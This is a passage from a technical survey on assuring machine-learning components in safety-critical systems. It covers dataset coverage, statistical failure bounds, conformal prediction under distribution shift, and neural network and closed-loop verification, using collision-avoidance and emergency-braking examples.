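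The explanation fits VCAS's time to closest approach only loosely, and it fails for the intruder's speed, where D is about 218 times V²/2 although there are only 20 bins. The bin coverage of 89.65% is also impossible with 100 bins, so that figure may come from a different set of bins.

Rescaling V changes the overall verdict on HCAS's distance to the intruder. That parameter has data in every bin and an "Excellent" divergence, but its rescaled V is only "Moderate", and Stefani and colleagues suggest requiring "Good" or better on both measures. The overall verdict on altitude stays the same, because altitude had already failed for having empty bins.

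The researchers attribute the milder V ratings for altitude, vertical rate and bearing to empty bins, which inflate D. Empty bins cannot explain the result for bearing, where the data filled 99.41% of the bins. One empty bin out of 100 adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁶), or about 0.09, to a divergence of 1.12. With the rescaled values, all three parameters fail on both measures. With the count in each bin, an assessor could determine whether empty bins explain the difference, so developers should supply the counts along with the ratings.

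### When every parameter matches but the combinations do not

Suppose it rains in 10% of encounters and 10% take place at night, both in the dataset and on the road. A test of either parameter finds a perfect match, with D and V equal to zero. The combinations can still differ:

| | Share of dataset | Share on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at night | 1% | 5% |
| Rain by day | 9% | 5% |
| Dry night | 9% | 5% |
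| Dry day | 81% | 85% |

Rain and night each total 10% in both columns, but rainy nights are five times as common on the road as in the dataset. A developer could easily produce such a dataset by recording rain and darkness on separate trips. If headlight glare on wet roads blinds the detector, tests on this dataset would reveal few of those failures.

Comparing the four combinations does reveal the mismatch, with D = 0.063 and V = 0.31. The study's scales rate D "Good" and V "Poor", so the labels are again of little help in judging the mismatch.

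Stefani and colleagues compare one parameter at a time, so their method cannot find a mismatch in how often conditions occur together. Extending it to combinations requires a target frequency for each combination, which engineers can derive with Wiesbrock's probabilistic ontology if its list of dependencies is complete. It also requires far more data. Two parameters with 100 bins each have 10,000 combinations, so an average of five records per combination requires 50,000 independent records.

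### Counting combinations

Engineers can also check whether each combination of parameter values occurs at all, without considering how often it should occur. Pairwise coverage requires every pair of values of any two parameters to appear in the data. Full combinatorial coverage requires every combination of values across all the parameters. For m parameters with b bins each, there are b²·m(m − 1)/2 pairs but bᵐ full combinations.

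| Parameters, with 10 bins each | Pairs of values | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 10,000,000,000 |

One record with ten parameters covers 45 pairs of parameter values, so fewer than 200 well-chosen records can cover all 4,500 pairs. This makes pairwise coverage feasible for large domains. EASA's means of compliance for objective LM-16 requires pairwise coverage, with developers evaluating the trained model's performance across all pairs of ODD parameters.

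Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions. For example, a dataset might contain four encounters: a dry day with a light coat, a dry night with a dark coat, a rainy day with a dark coat, and a rainy night with a light coat. These include every pair of values for weather, time and clothing, but not the combination of a dark coat and a rainy night.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a method intended to make full coverage manageable. The method groups related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and then works out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. It removes combinations that are impossible or not critical and divides the rest into bins, which should be finer where small differences matter more to safety.

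For VCAS, the chosen bins gave 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced these to 192,000 by using a single bin for the previous advisory and another for the intruder's vertical rate, since the intruder flew level in their scenarios. They then applied two constraints. The first removes altitude differences too large to produce a conflict in the time left. In this version of the domain, the altitude difference is at most 1,500 feet, a near mid-air collision means a vertical gap of no more than 100 feet, and the aircraft climbs or descends by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest relevant difference is therefore

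h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

With ten seconds left, this is 633 feet. From about 26 seconds upwards, the whole altitude range remains relevant.

The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together, the constraints reduce the number of combinations from 192,000 to 76,416. The simulations had covered 6,455 of the original combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the remaining ones (2.62%). Coverage fell because the constraints removed a larger share of the covered combinations than of all combinations. A dataset from the same series of experiments had filled almost 90% of the bins for altitude alone.

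Stefani and colleagues claim that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. The altitude limit supports that claim as long as the intruder flies level, because it is based on the fastest possible approach. The second constraint, which removes combinations where the aircraft are moving apart, is harder to justify. If an aircraft is 300 feet below the intruder and still descending with 20 seconds left, a wrong advisory to climb could bring it back to the intruder's altitude in about six seconds, plus the time needed to reverse direction. The altitude limit keeps this state, but the second constraint removes it, so the coverage check no longer requires a test there.

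Using one bin for the previous advisory can also leave some of the network's responses untested. The network receives that advisory as an input and may respond differently to the same geometry under each of the nine possible values, so testing one value does not test the other eight.

The most useful output is the list of missing combinations, which engineers can use to simulate new encounters. Adding these encounters changes the proportions in the dataset, so engineers have to repeat the representativeness test or keep a separate dataset for estimating failure rates.

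A combination also counts as covered as soon as it contains one record, even if the network gave the wrong answer for that record. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. They add that evenly spread inputs may not be evenly spread inside the network, which can treat two very similar inputs differently.

### What the parameter list leaves out

All these tests check only the parameters that someone has listed. If two sets of street images match in weather, time of day and pedestrian distance, they receive identical scores, even if only one includes pedestrians in dark coats against dark hedges. Finer bins or more records do not help, because the scores do not measure clothing or background. EASA acknowledges that checking such parameters alone may be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can codify every possible background.

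The guidance also describes a method that works on the images themselves. Developers build a function, called a distribution discriminator, that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the right distribution. They then check that it gives high values for suitable datasets and low values for unsuitable ones. This method doesn't need a parameter list, but developers still need examples they already know are suitable. If those examples contain no dark coats, the discriminator could still give a high value to a dataset without them.

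The trained model can reveal some of the missing parameters. The MLEAP study for EASA recommends using both the model's behaviour and requirements derived from the ODD to improve the data. Suppose a detector finds most pedestrians at dusk but misses a cluster of them with the same values for the listed parameters as the rest. Engineers can look at those images, notice the coats, add clothing and background to the list, and repeat the tests. They can do this only if the dataset contains such pedestrians.

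Selecting encounters at random can capture conditions that nobody listed, but it may still miss rare ones. A condition present in 1 encounter in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 independently chosen encounters and a 5% chance of being absent from 3,000.

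## Turning test results into a bound on failure

Engineers can calculate how likely a random sample is to miss a rare condition. Applying the same calculation to failures is the simplest way to turn a test with no failures into an upper bound on the failure rate.

### From a clean test to an upper limit

Suppose a braking system fails in each encounter with probability p, independently of all other encounters. It gets through n encounters without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

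(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. The braking requirement, derived earlier from a tolerable collision rate, allows 1 missed encounter in 100,000. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 300,000 encounters. At one encounter per 100 hours, the test takes 30 million hours of driving, or 34 years for a hundred cars running day and night.

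A good system can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000,000, ten times better than required, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 encounters. With one failure, the upper limit becomes 4.74/n, so the team needs about 474,000 encounters in total.

The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that the system is safe. A system just over the limit passes one time in 20. If a team retrains and retests its detector after every failure, and 20 successive versions are all just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An assessor therefore needs to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

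For the bound to hold, the encounters must also be independent draws from operating conditions, all with the same unchanged version of the system, and somebody must notice every failure.

### The classic infeasibility results

Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA did this kind of calculation for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A single copy under test would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

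They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six fixes. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The fitted trend reaches that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take around 340,000 years. Retraining a network on its failures resembles this cycle, as does tracking how often human drivers take over from an automated car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept extrapolating the trend in takeovers for planning but not as a basis for safety decisions.

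Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They considered this exception irrelevant to flight control, which needs new outputs many times a second.

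Emergency braking comes closer to it. If a simulated encounter lasts two seconds, one computer running at normal speed can simulate 300,000 of them in about a week. The team then has to show that the simulated encounters look like real ones and arise as they do on the road, which real driving would have ensured. Simulating only encounters also works only for missed pedestrians. Ghost braking can happen at any moment, so to test for it the team would have to simulate ordinary driving as well.

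The best-known figures for cars come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They used American human drivers in 2013 as the benchmark and calculated the miles needed to support three claims at 95% confidence.

| Claim about the automated car | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
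|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, after a test without failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock call even these numbers optimistic because they treat the human fatality rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

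Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagrees and argues that millions of miles are typically enough, although his own method gives 1.9 billion for Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare. The zero-failure formula sets a minimum number of test miles. Ten million miles without a death exclude only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, 27 times the American average.

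Large fleets accumulate miles faster. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculates that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and expects widespread deployment to be the true test. But the public would be exposed to the risk before this evidence was available, and if the software were updated during those weeks, it may be unclear which version the evidence applies to.

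Standards bodies and researchers had reached similar conclusions about conventional software. IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest integrity level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

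### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound assumes no prior knowledge of the system. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as simulations or a verified backup function, and can use Bayesian inference to combine it with test results. They start with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, and update it with the results.

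Nobody can justify a complete prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues point out that a prior chosen for mathematical convenience adds assumptions the engineer never meant to make, and that the result depends heavily on them after a test with few or no failures. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most g". Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement, and the method reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives.

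For a test without failures, the least favourable prior has only two points. It places the engineers' confidence θ on the goal g itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the rest just above the required limit p, the best rate that still violates it. After n clean encounters, the probability that the system meets the requirement is therefore at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

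Suppose the team designed the braking system for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and has to show 1 in 100,000 with 95% probability. The formula gives the following test lengths:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | None |

A justified confidence of 90% reduces the required driving from 30 million hours to 8.3 million. The last row shows that the method cannot check the prior. A team that starts with 95% confidence needs no test at all, so the assessor has to examine where that confidence came from.

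A failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing needed. The engineers must then also state the lowest credible failure rate, say 1 in a billion because of hardware faults. The least favourable prior now places the 90% on that rate, at which a failure during the test would be almost impossible, so observing one is strong evidence that the goal has not been met. By the same theorem, the team needs about a million encounters to get back to 95%. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the study, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives if 43 deaths occurred during testing.

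Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. This is easier for a simple backup function with no learned parts than for a new neural network, because it is hard to say which earlier networks count as similar.

The record of failures also has to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record when a component failed but not how. In their example, a monitor that can intervene in the driving makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record these simply as four failures. They found that an assessor using such a log can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious.

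Sorting failures into types also takes work. If a car brakes and nobody is hurt, an analyst has to work out whether braking was necessary by reconstructing what would have happened otherwise, usually with a simulation. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about such judgements out of their calculations.

Bishop and colleagues describe a staged approach called confidence bootstrapping. A small fleet starts with a bound that covers only a limited period of future operation, and each period without a failure supports a longer or larger deployment. The team has less to demonstrate at first, but other road users are exposed to the remaining risk while the evidence accumulates.

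### Making rare events common

The weighting that corrects a test with too much low sun also lets engineers test rare dangerous encounters far more often than they occur in operation. Importance sampling, the general form of this method, weights each test case by its probability in operation divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed cases' weights divided by the total number of test cases.

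Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge, and the detector misses 10% of these pedestrians and no others. The overall miss rate is then 1 in 100,000. A team that samples encounters as they occur needs about 10 million to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If half of the test cases have the dark coat and hedge, each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the team needs about 1,900 cases for the same precision.

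The saving depends on two pieces of knowledge. The weight assumes a frequency of 1 in 10,000, so if the true frequency is 1 in 2,000, the real risk is five times the estimate. The team must also have known where the failures were. About 950 of the 1,900 cases are ordinary encounters, and a second, unsuspected failure mode that affects 1 in 10,000 ordinary encounters would have a 91% chance of going undetected. That mode alone would put the system at ten times its limit. By the zero-failure formula, 950 cases without a failure rule out only rates above 0.3%. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of tests needed to measure a known hazard, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones.

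Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to traffic. They used recorded human driving to model the other vehicles, then trained a network to decide when one of those vehicles should make a dangerous manoeuvre. Uneventful driving would have dominated the training data, so they kept only the safety-critical moments. They then drove a real automated car among simulated vehicles on highway and urban test tracks. The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster while keeping the estimates unbiased.

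A comparable gain for the braking test would reduce 30 million hours to between 300 and 30,000. The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the model of human drivers, so it is wrong wherever real drivers cut in more often or more sharply than modelled ones. Simulated vehicles also provide little evidence about perception, because a camera cannot record a vehicle that exists only in a computer. Salako and Muhammad mention a related call by another group for better-founded rules in scenario-based testing on when to stop, how to estimate the remaining risk and what to claim about a simulator's fidelity.

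### Bounding an error with conformal prediction

The bounds so far concern how often a system fails. A planner may instead need a limit on how wrong a single perception result can be, for example how many metres off the estimated distance to a pedestrian could be. Conformal prediction computes such a limit from a sample of past errors, without assuming anything about how the network works or the shape of the error distribution.

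The engineers first freeze the network. They then collect calibration data, which the network has not seen in training, and calculate a score for each encounter. Here the score is the largest distance error during the encounter. Suppose nine encounters give these scores, in metres:

0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 2.1.

If the tenth encounter comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it exceeds all nine others with at most a 1 in 10 probability. The planner can therefore subtract 2.1 metres from every estimated distance in the next encounter, and with at least 90% probability the pedestrian will be no closer than the reduced estimates. In general, for n scores and a permitted error probability α, the limit is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in ascending order. With 99 encounters and α = 5%, that is the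 95th score. Verification tools can use such a limit as the assumed sensor error in a proof about the closed loop.

For a classifier, the same procedure produces a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that contains the correct label with the chosen probability.

The argument holds only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive frames of an approach are not, because errors tend to shrink as the car gets closer. Using one score per encounter avoids that problem. Even then, if the planner brakes earlier because of the 2.1 metres, the car sees pedestrians from different distances than it did during calibration, and the engineers have to collect new scores with the modified planner in control.

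The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 10% of encounters happen in low sun, an error limit with α = 5% may fail in half of those encounters and hold in all the rest. Engineers can calibrate separately for low sun if they have enough such encounters. For numerical predictions, *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) adds that the method tends to give error bands of roughly constant width, which may be too wide where the network is accurate and too narrow where it is not.

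Conformal prediction also needs large samples. For α = 1 in 100,000, the position (n + 1)(1 − α) exists only if there are at least 99,999 scores, and with exactly that many, the limit is the largest score. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With a single sample of that size, there is a 37% chance that new errors exceed the limit more often than 1 time in 100,000. To reduce that chance to 5%, the engineers need about 300,000 scores, the same number as for the zero-failure bound.

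### Choosing a setting from scenarios

Engineers often use data to choose a setting and want a guarantee for the result. Suppose a team wants the shortest distance at which the car can start to brake and still stop in time in all N recorded encounters. In the scenario approach, the team replaces the infinitely many encounters that could occur with these N sampled ones, solves the resulting optimisation problem, and bounds the probability that the car will fail to stop in time in a new encounter.

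Campi and Garatti proved the standard bound in 2008. For a convex problem (roughly, one without separate local optima) with d adjustable quantities, the violation probability exceeds r with a probability of at most

Σ C(N, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

With a single quantity, such as the braking distance, the sum reduces to (1 − r)ᴺ, which gives the zero-failure bound again. Each further quantity gives the optimiser another way to fit the encounters in the sample, so the team needs a larger sample. For r = 1 in 100,000 and 95% confidence, the team needs about 474,000 encounters for two quantities and about 1.57 million for ten.

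The theorem applies to choosing a few settings around a trained network, but not to training the network, because training involves millions of weights and is not a convex problem. As with conformal prediction, the new encounter must come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, but the theorem also requires the samples to be independent.

### What a shift does to the bound

All of these bounds apply to the distribution the test cases came from. If the system encounters a different distribution in operation, how much the bounds weaken depends on how engineers measure the difference.

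One common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. A failure is an event, so

operational risk ≤ test risk + total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.01 and the test has shown a risk of 1 in 100,000, the bound on the operational risk is 0.01001, about a thousand times the target. This worst case could arise if a car moved to a town where 1% of encounters involve a type of scooter its detector never recognises, with everything else unchanged.

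Dataset ratings give no protection at this level. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(D/2) for a divergence D. A divergence just under 0.05, rated "Excellent" on the scale proposed by Stefani and colleagues, allows a distance of up to about 0.16. That limit applies only to the binned parameters, so the distance between the full image distributions can be larger.

A bounded density ratio gives a much more useful result. If no event is more than B times as probable in operation as in the test, then

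operational risk ≤ B × test risk.

For the dataset in which low sun had a 5% share instead of the proper 10%, the total variation distance is 0.05, so the first bound allows an operational risk 5,000 times the target. If images within each condition follow the same distribution as on the road, no event is more than twice as probable in operation as in the dataset, and the second bound allows only twice the target. The team could then compensate by testing 600,000 encounters instead of 300,000.

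Data alone can hardly establish the ratio. It is infinite if operation includes something the test could never have contained, such as the unfamiliar scooter. To have a 95% chance of finding a condition that affects 1 encounter in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 encounters from operation, which they could have used to measure the failure rate directly. Support for a bounded ratio therefore has to come mainly from how engineers collected the data, for instance by random selection from the same fleet on the same roads.

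### Conformal methods with a budget for shift

Li and colleagues use conformal prediction to illustrate what happens when an assumption fails, because engineers can't rely on its finite-sample guarantee once the distribution shifts. Researchers have responded with versions that tolerate a limited shift. In the simplest, engineers who want 95% coverage in operation and allow for a total variation distance of 0.01 calibrate for 96%, because a shift of that size can lower coverage by at most one percentage point.

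*Conformal Prediction under Lévy–Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) uses one budget for small changes that affect every score and another for a small share of scores that may change arbitrarily. Suppose a slightly worse camera adds up to 0.3 metres to any distance error, and 2% of encounters are of a kind missing from the calibration data. For 95% coverage with 99 calibration scores, the engineers take the 97th score instead of the 95th and add 0.3 metres. Separate budgets help because a shift that changes every image slightly can have a very large total variation distance.

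*Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, by Xu and colleagues (2025), instead trains the model so that its scores change less between the two distributions. This reduces the loss of coverage but still requires data from the new conditions.

The team has to supply the budget, either from an engineering argument, such as a laboratory comparison of two cameras, or from differences seen between earlier deployments, which assumes that the next one will be no more unusual. They can also estimate it from labelled encounters in operation. With 1,000 of these, a standard inequality (Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz) fixes the distribution of the scores only to within about 0.04. That is tolerable for a target of 90% coverage, but for a target of 1 failure in 100,000, the budget for arbitrary changes must itself be smaller than 1 in 100,000. Confirming such a budget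 with this inequality would take about 18 billion encounters.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists as an open research question whether analyzing the task can bound the shift a system will meet. Until someone answers it, a shift-robust guarantee is best read as a conditional statement that the error limit holds if the shift stays within a given size.

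### Can a statistical guarantee be enough?

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that the realistic goal is a statistical guarantee that the error probability is at most ε, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. They consider it infeasible to prove the complete absence of failures because the environment is uncertain. Assessors sometimes claim that simple conventional software is "possibly perfect", but they do not expect a learned model to achieve this status because failures in such models are too easy to find.

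They do not expect the network to achieve this alone, so their design adds a monitor. The monitor groups the network's past decisions into boxes of similar internal features and labels each box good or bad. It accepts a decision if the new input lands in a good box, and otherwise rejects the decision or issues a warning. Engineers then bound the error probability within each box and the probability that future inputs land in a labelled box. In 2023, combining the two bounds into one guarantee was still future work.

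The monitor helps because a pedestrian unlike anything in the records can lead to a warning instead of a silent miss, but data are still needed. Bensalem and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality as one tool for the individual boxes. It requires about 15 billion samples in a box to bound an error probability to within 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. If no errors occur, 300,000 samples are enough, but samples from rare conditions accumulate slowly. Both calculations also assume that the samples follow the operational distribution. A very strict monitor could reject everything it has little data on, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rejects every input is safe but useless.

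Butler and Finelli's results support the opposing view, that statistical testing before deployment cannot demonstrate the rates required for catastrophic failures. The two positions conflict less than they seem, because they concern different rates. A component that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 encounters must get through 3,000 without a failure, which a team can collect and an assessor can check. The disagreement is about whether engineers can combine components tested at that level into a system with a much lower failure rate.

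Engineers usually propose a backup, such as the earlier radar function that has to catch 99% of the pedestrians the camera misses. To show that figure at 95% confidence, the team needs about 300 camera failures, all caught by the radar. If the camera misses 1 encounter in 1,000, collecting them takes about 300,000 encounters. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant software, arguing that when the required failure rates are this low, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently. Engineers can gather camera failures faster in simulation, but then they have to trust the simulator. Otherwise they need other evidence, such as a proof about the backup or a physical reason why the conditions that make the camera fail don't affect the radar.

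## Proving properties of the network and of the closed loop

The next encounter can end in failure even after 300,000 without one. A proof can rule out failures for every input in a stated set, including untested ones, however rare. But engineers have to describe that set mathematically, and the proof doesn't cover inputs outside it.

### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and tries to establish that

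f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

For a collision-avoidance network, X could be all encounters with an intruder close ahead, and Y all outputs other than "clear of conflict". The verifier proves the statement, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Because X usually contains far too many inputs to try one by one, verifiers calculate with whole sets. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

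h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The function max(0, z), called ReLU, is a very common building block of neural networks. A small network with two ReLU units can compute y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. Interval bounds are calculated for each unit separately. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. But y equals |x| and never exceeds 1. A value of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval bounds therefore cannot prove the requirement y ≤ 1.5, although it is true.

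One remedy is branching, which splits the problem into cases. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. The same bound holds for x between 0 and 1, and the two cases together prove the requirement. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, so no known algorithm avoids such growth in every case.

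Linear relaxation reduces the need to branch. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing each unit with its line gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels because the lines, unlike the intervals, describe how each unit depends on the input. The bound is exact here, but in deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up. The best tools therefore combine the two ideas by computing linear bounds, splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose, and repeating.

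### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

The 45 ACAS Xu networks became the standard test case for this work. Each covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 hidden units in six layers. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties of these networks and tried to prove them with Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method for linear inequalities to ReLU units. Reluplex splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary, but the original runs still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

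That history comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), and the competition still uses the same networks. It checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 statements. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per statement, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of the statements are false. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but this doesn't show whether a real encounter could produce that input.

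The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of the results:

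| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Question | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Do the advisories satisfy the ten properties? | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft equipment | 60,000 to 262,000 | Does the prediction stay in range and change in the right direction? | 62 of 62 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Is the certificate valid for every state in a bounded region? | 12 of 12 |
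| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Can a small change to the pixels alter the label? | 160 of 200 |

The 94% cannot be used to predict how often verification would succeed on a new network, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its questions and time limits, and some deliberately leave out the easy cases. The difficulty of verification depends less on the size of the network than on the size of the input set. Every tool can fail even on a small network if the inputs vary a lot, and a large network may be manageable if they vary only slightly.

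An assessor also has to trust the verifier, which is a large program. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A false claim of a counterexample is easy to detect, but a wrong proof can go unnoticed, so the organisers include some networks with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an assessor can at least ask for the same result from two tools that share no code.

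### Following the closed loop

A network can satisfy its properties and still steer a machine into an obstacle, because the effect of its commands depends on how the machine moves. Closed-loop verification therefore combines the network with equations for that motion. A verification tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give in them, and uses the equations to compute a set containing every state the machine could be in one step later. It repeats this up to a time limit. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the modelled machine is safe up to that limit.

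Suppose an aircraft taxis within 1 metre of the centreline. Its offset is x, and every second a network shifts it sideways by u, so that

x_next = x + u.

The network has learned to command roughly u = −0.5x, which halves the offset at each step. A tool that bounds the command separately from the offset computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, and therefore −1.5 to 1.5 metres for x_next. This range is half again as wide as the starting range, when it should be half as wide. After ten steps the computed range is ±58 metres, although the aircraft is within a millimetre of the centreline.

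The cause is the same as in the network with two hidden units. The tool combines an aircraft 1 metre to the right with a command meant for one that is 1 metre to the left. Linear bounds fix this too. If the tool can show that u always lies within 0.05 of −0.5x, then x_next lies within 0.05 of 0.5x. The range shrinks to ±0.55 metres after one step and then approaches ±0.1 metres.

Real equations of motion are rarely this simple. The exact set of reachable states can have a complicated curved shape, so tools enclose it in a simpler shape. Each enclosure adds states that the machine cannot reach, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

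Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on 12 closed-loop benchmarks in 2026. The controllers are small. The one for a quadrotor with 12 state variables has three hidden layers of 64 units. One tool, CORA, proved the requirement in 14 of 23 cases, showed a violation in seven and left two undecided. One of these two was a spacecraft docking manoeuvre that starts anywhere in a square 36 metres wide. Simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew too large to be useful.

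The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In a navigation task, two controllers of the same size had to pass an obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the one with standard training, but 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The set of starting states deserves as much attention as the verification result. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after its developers cut the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size, leaving 2.6% of the original volume. Li and colleagues found that safety guarantees in the literature often depend on such limits and urge researchers to state them explicitly.

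A benchmark based on VCAS, the collision-avoidance system for climbs and descents, shows that a result can also depend on the pilot's behaviour. The aircraft descends towards an intruder about 130 feet below it and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. At an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved this for a pilot who always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation for a pilot who always picks the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The requirement held for both pilots at 19.5 feet per second and for neither at 25.5 or 28.5.

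Even two "verified" results do not cover every way a pilot might respond. Later advisories depend on earlier responses, so the acceleration that looks worst now may not be the worst over ten seconds. Nor does "falsified" mean a near collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

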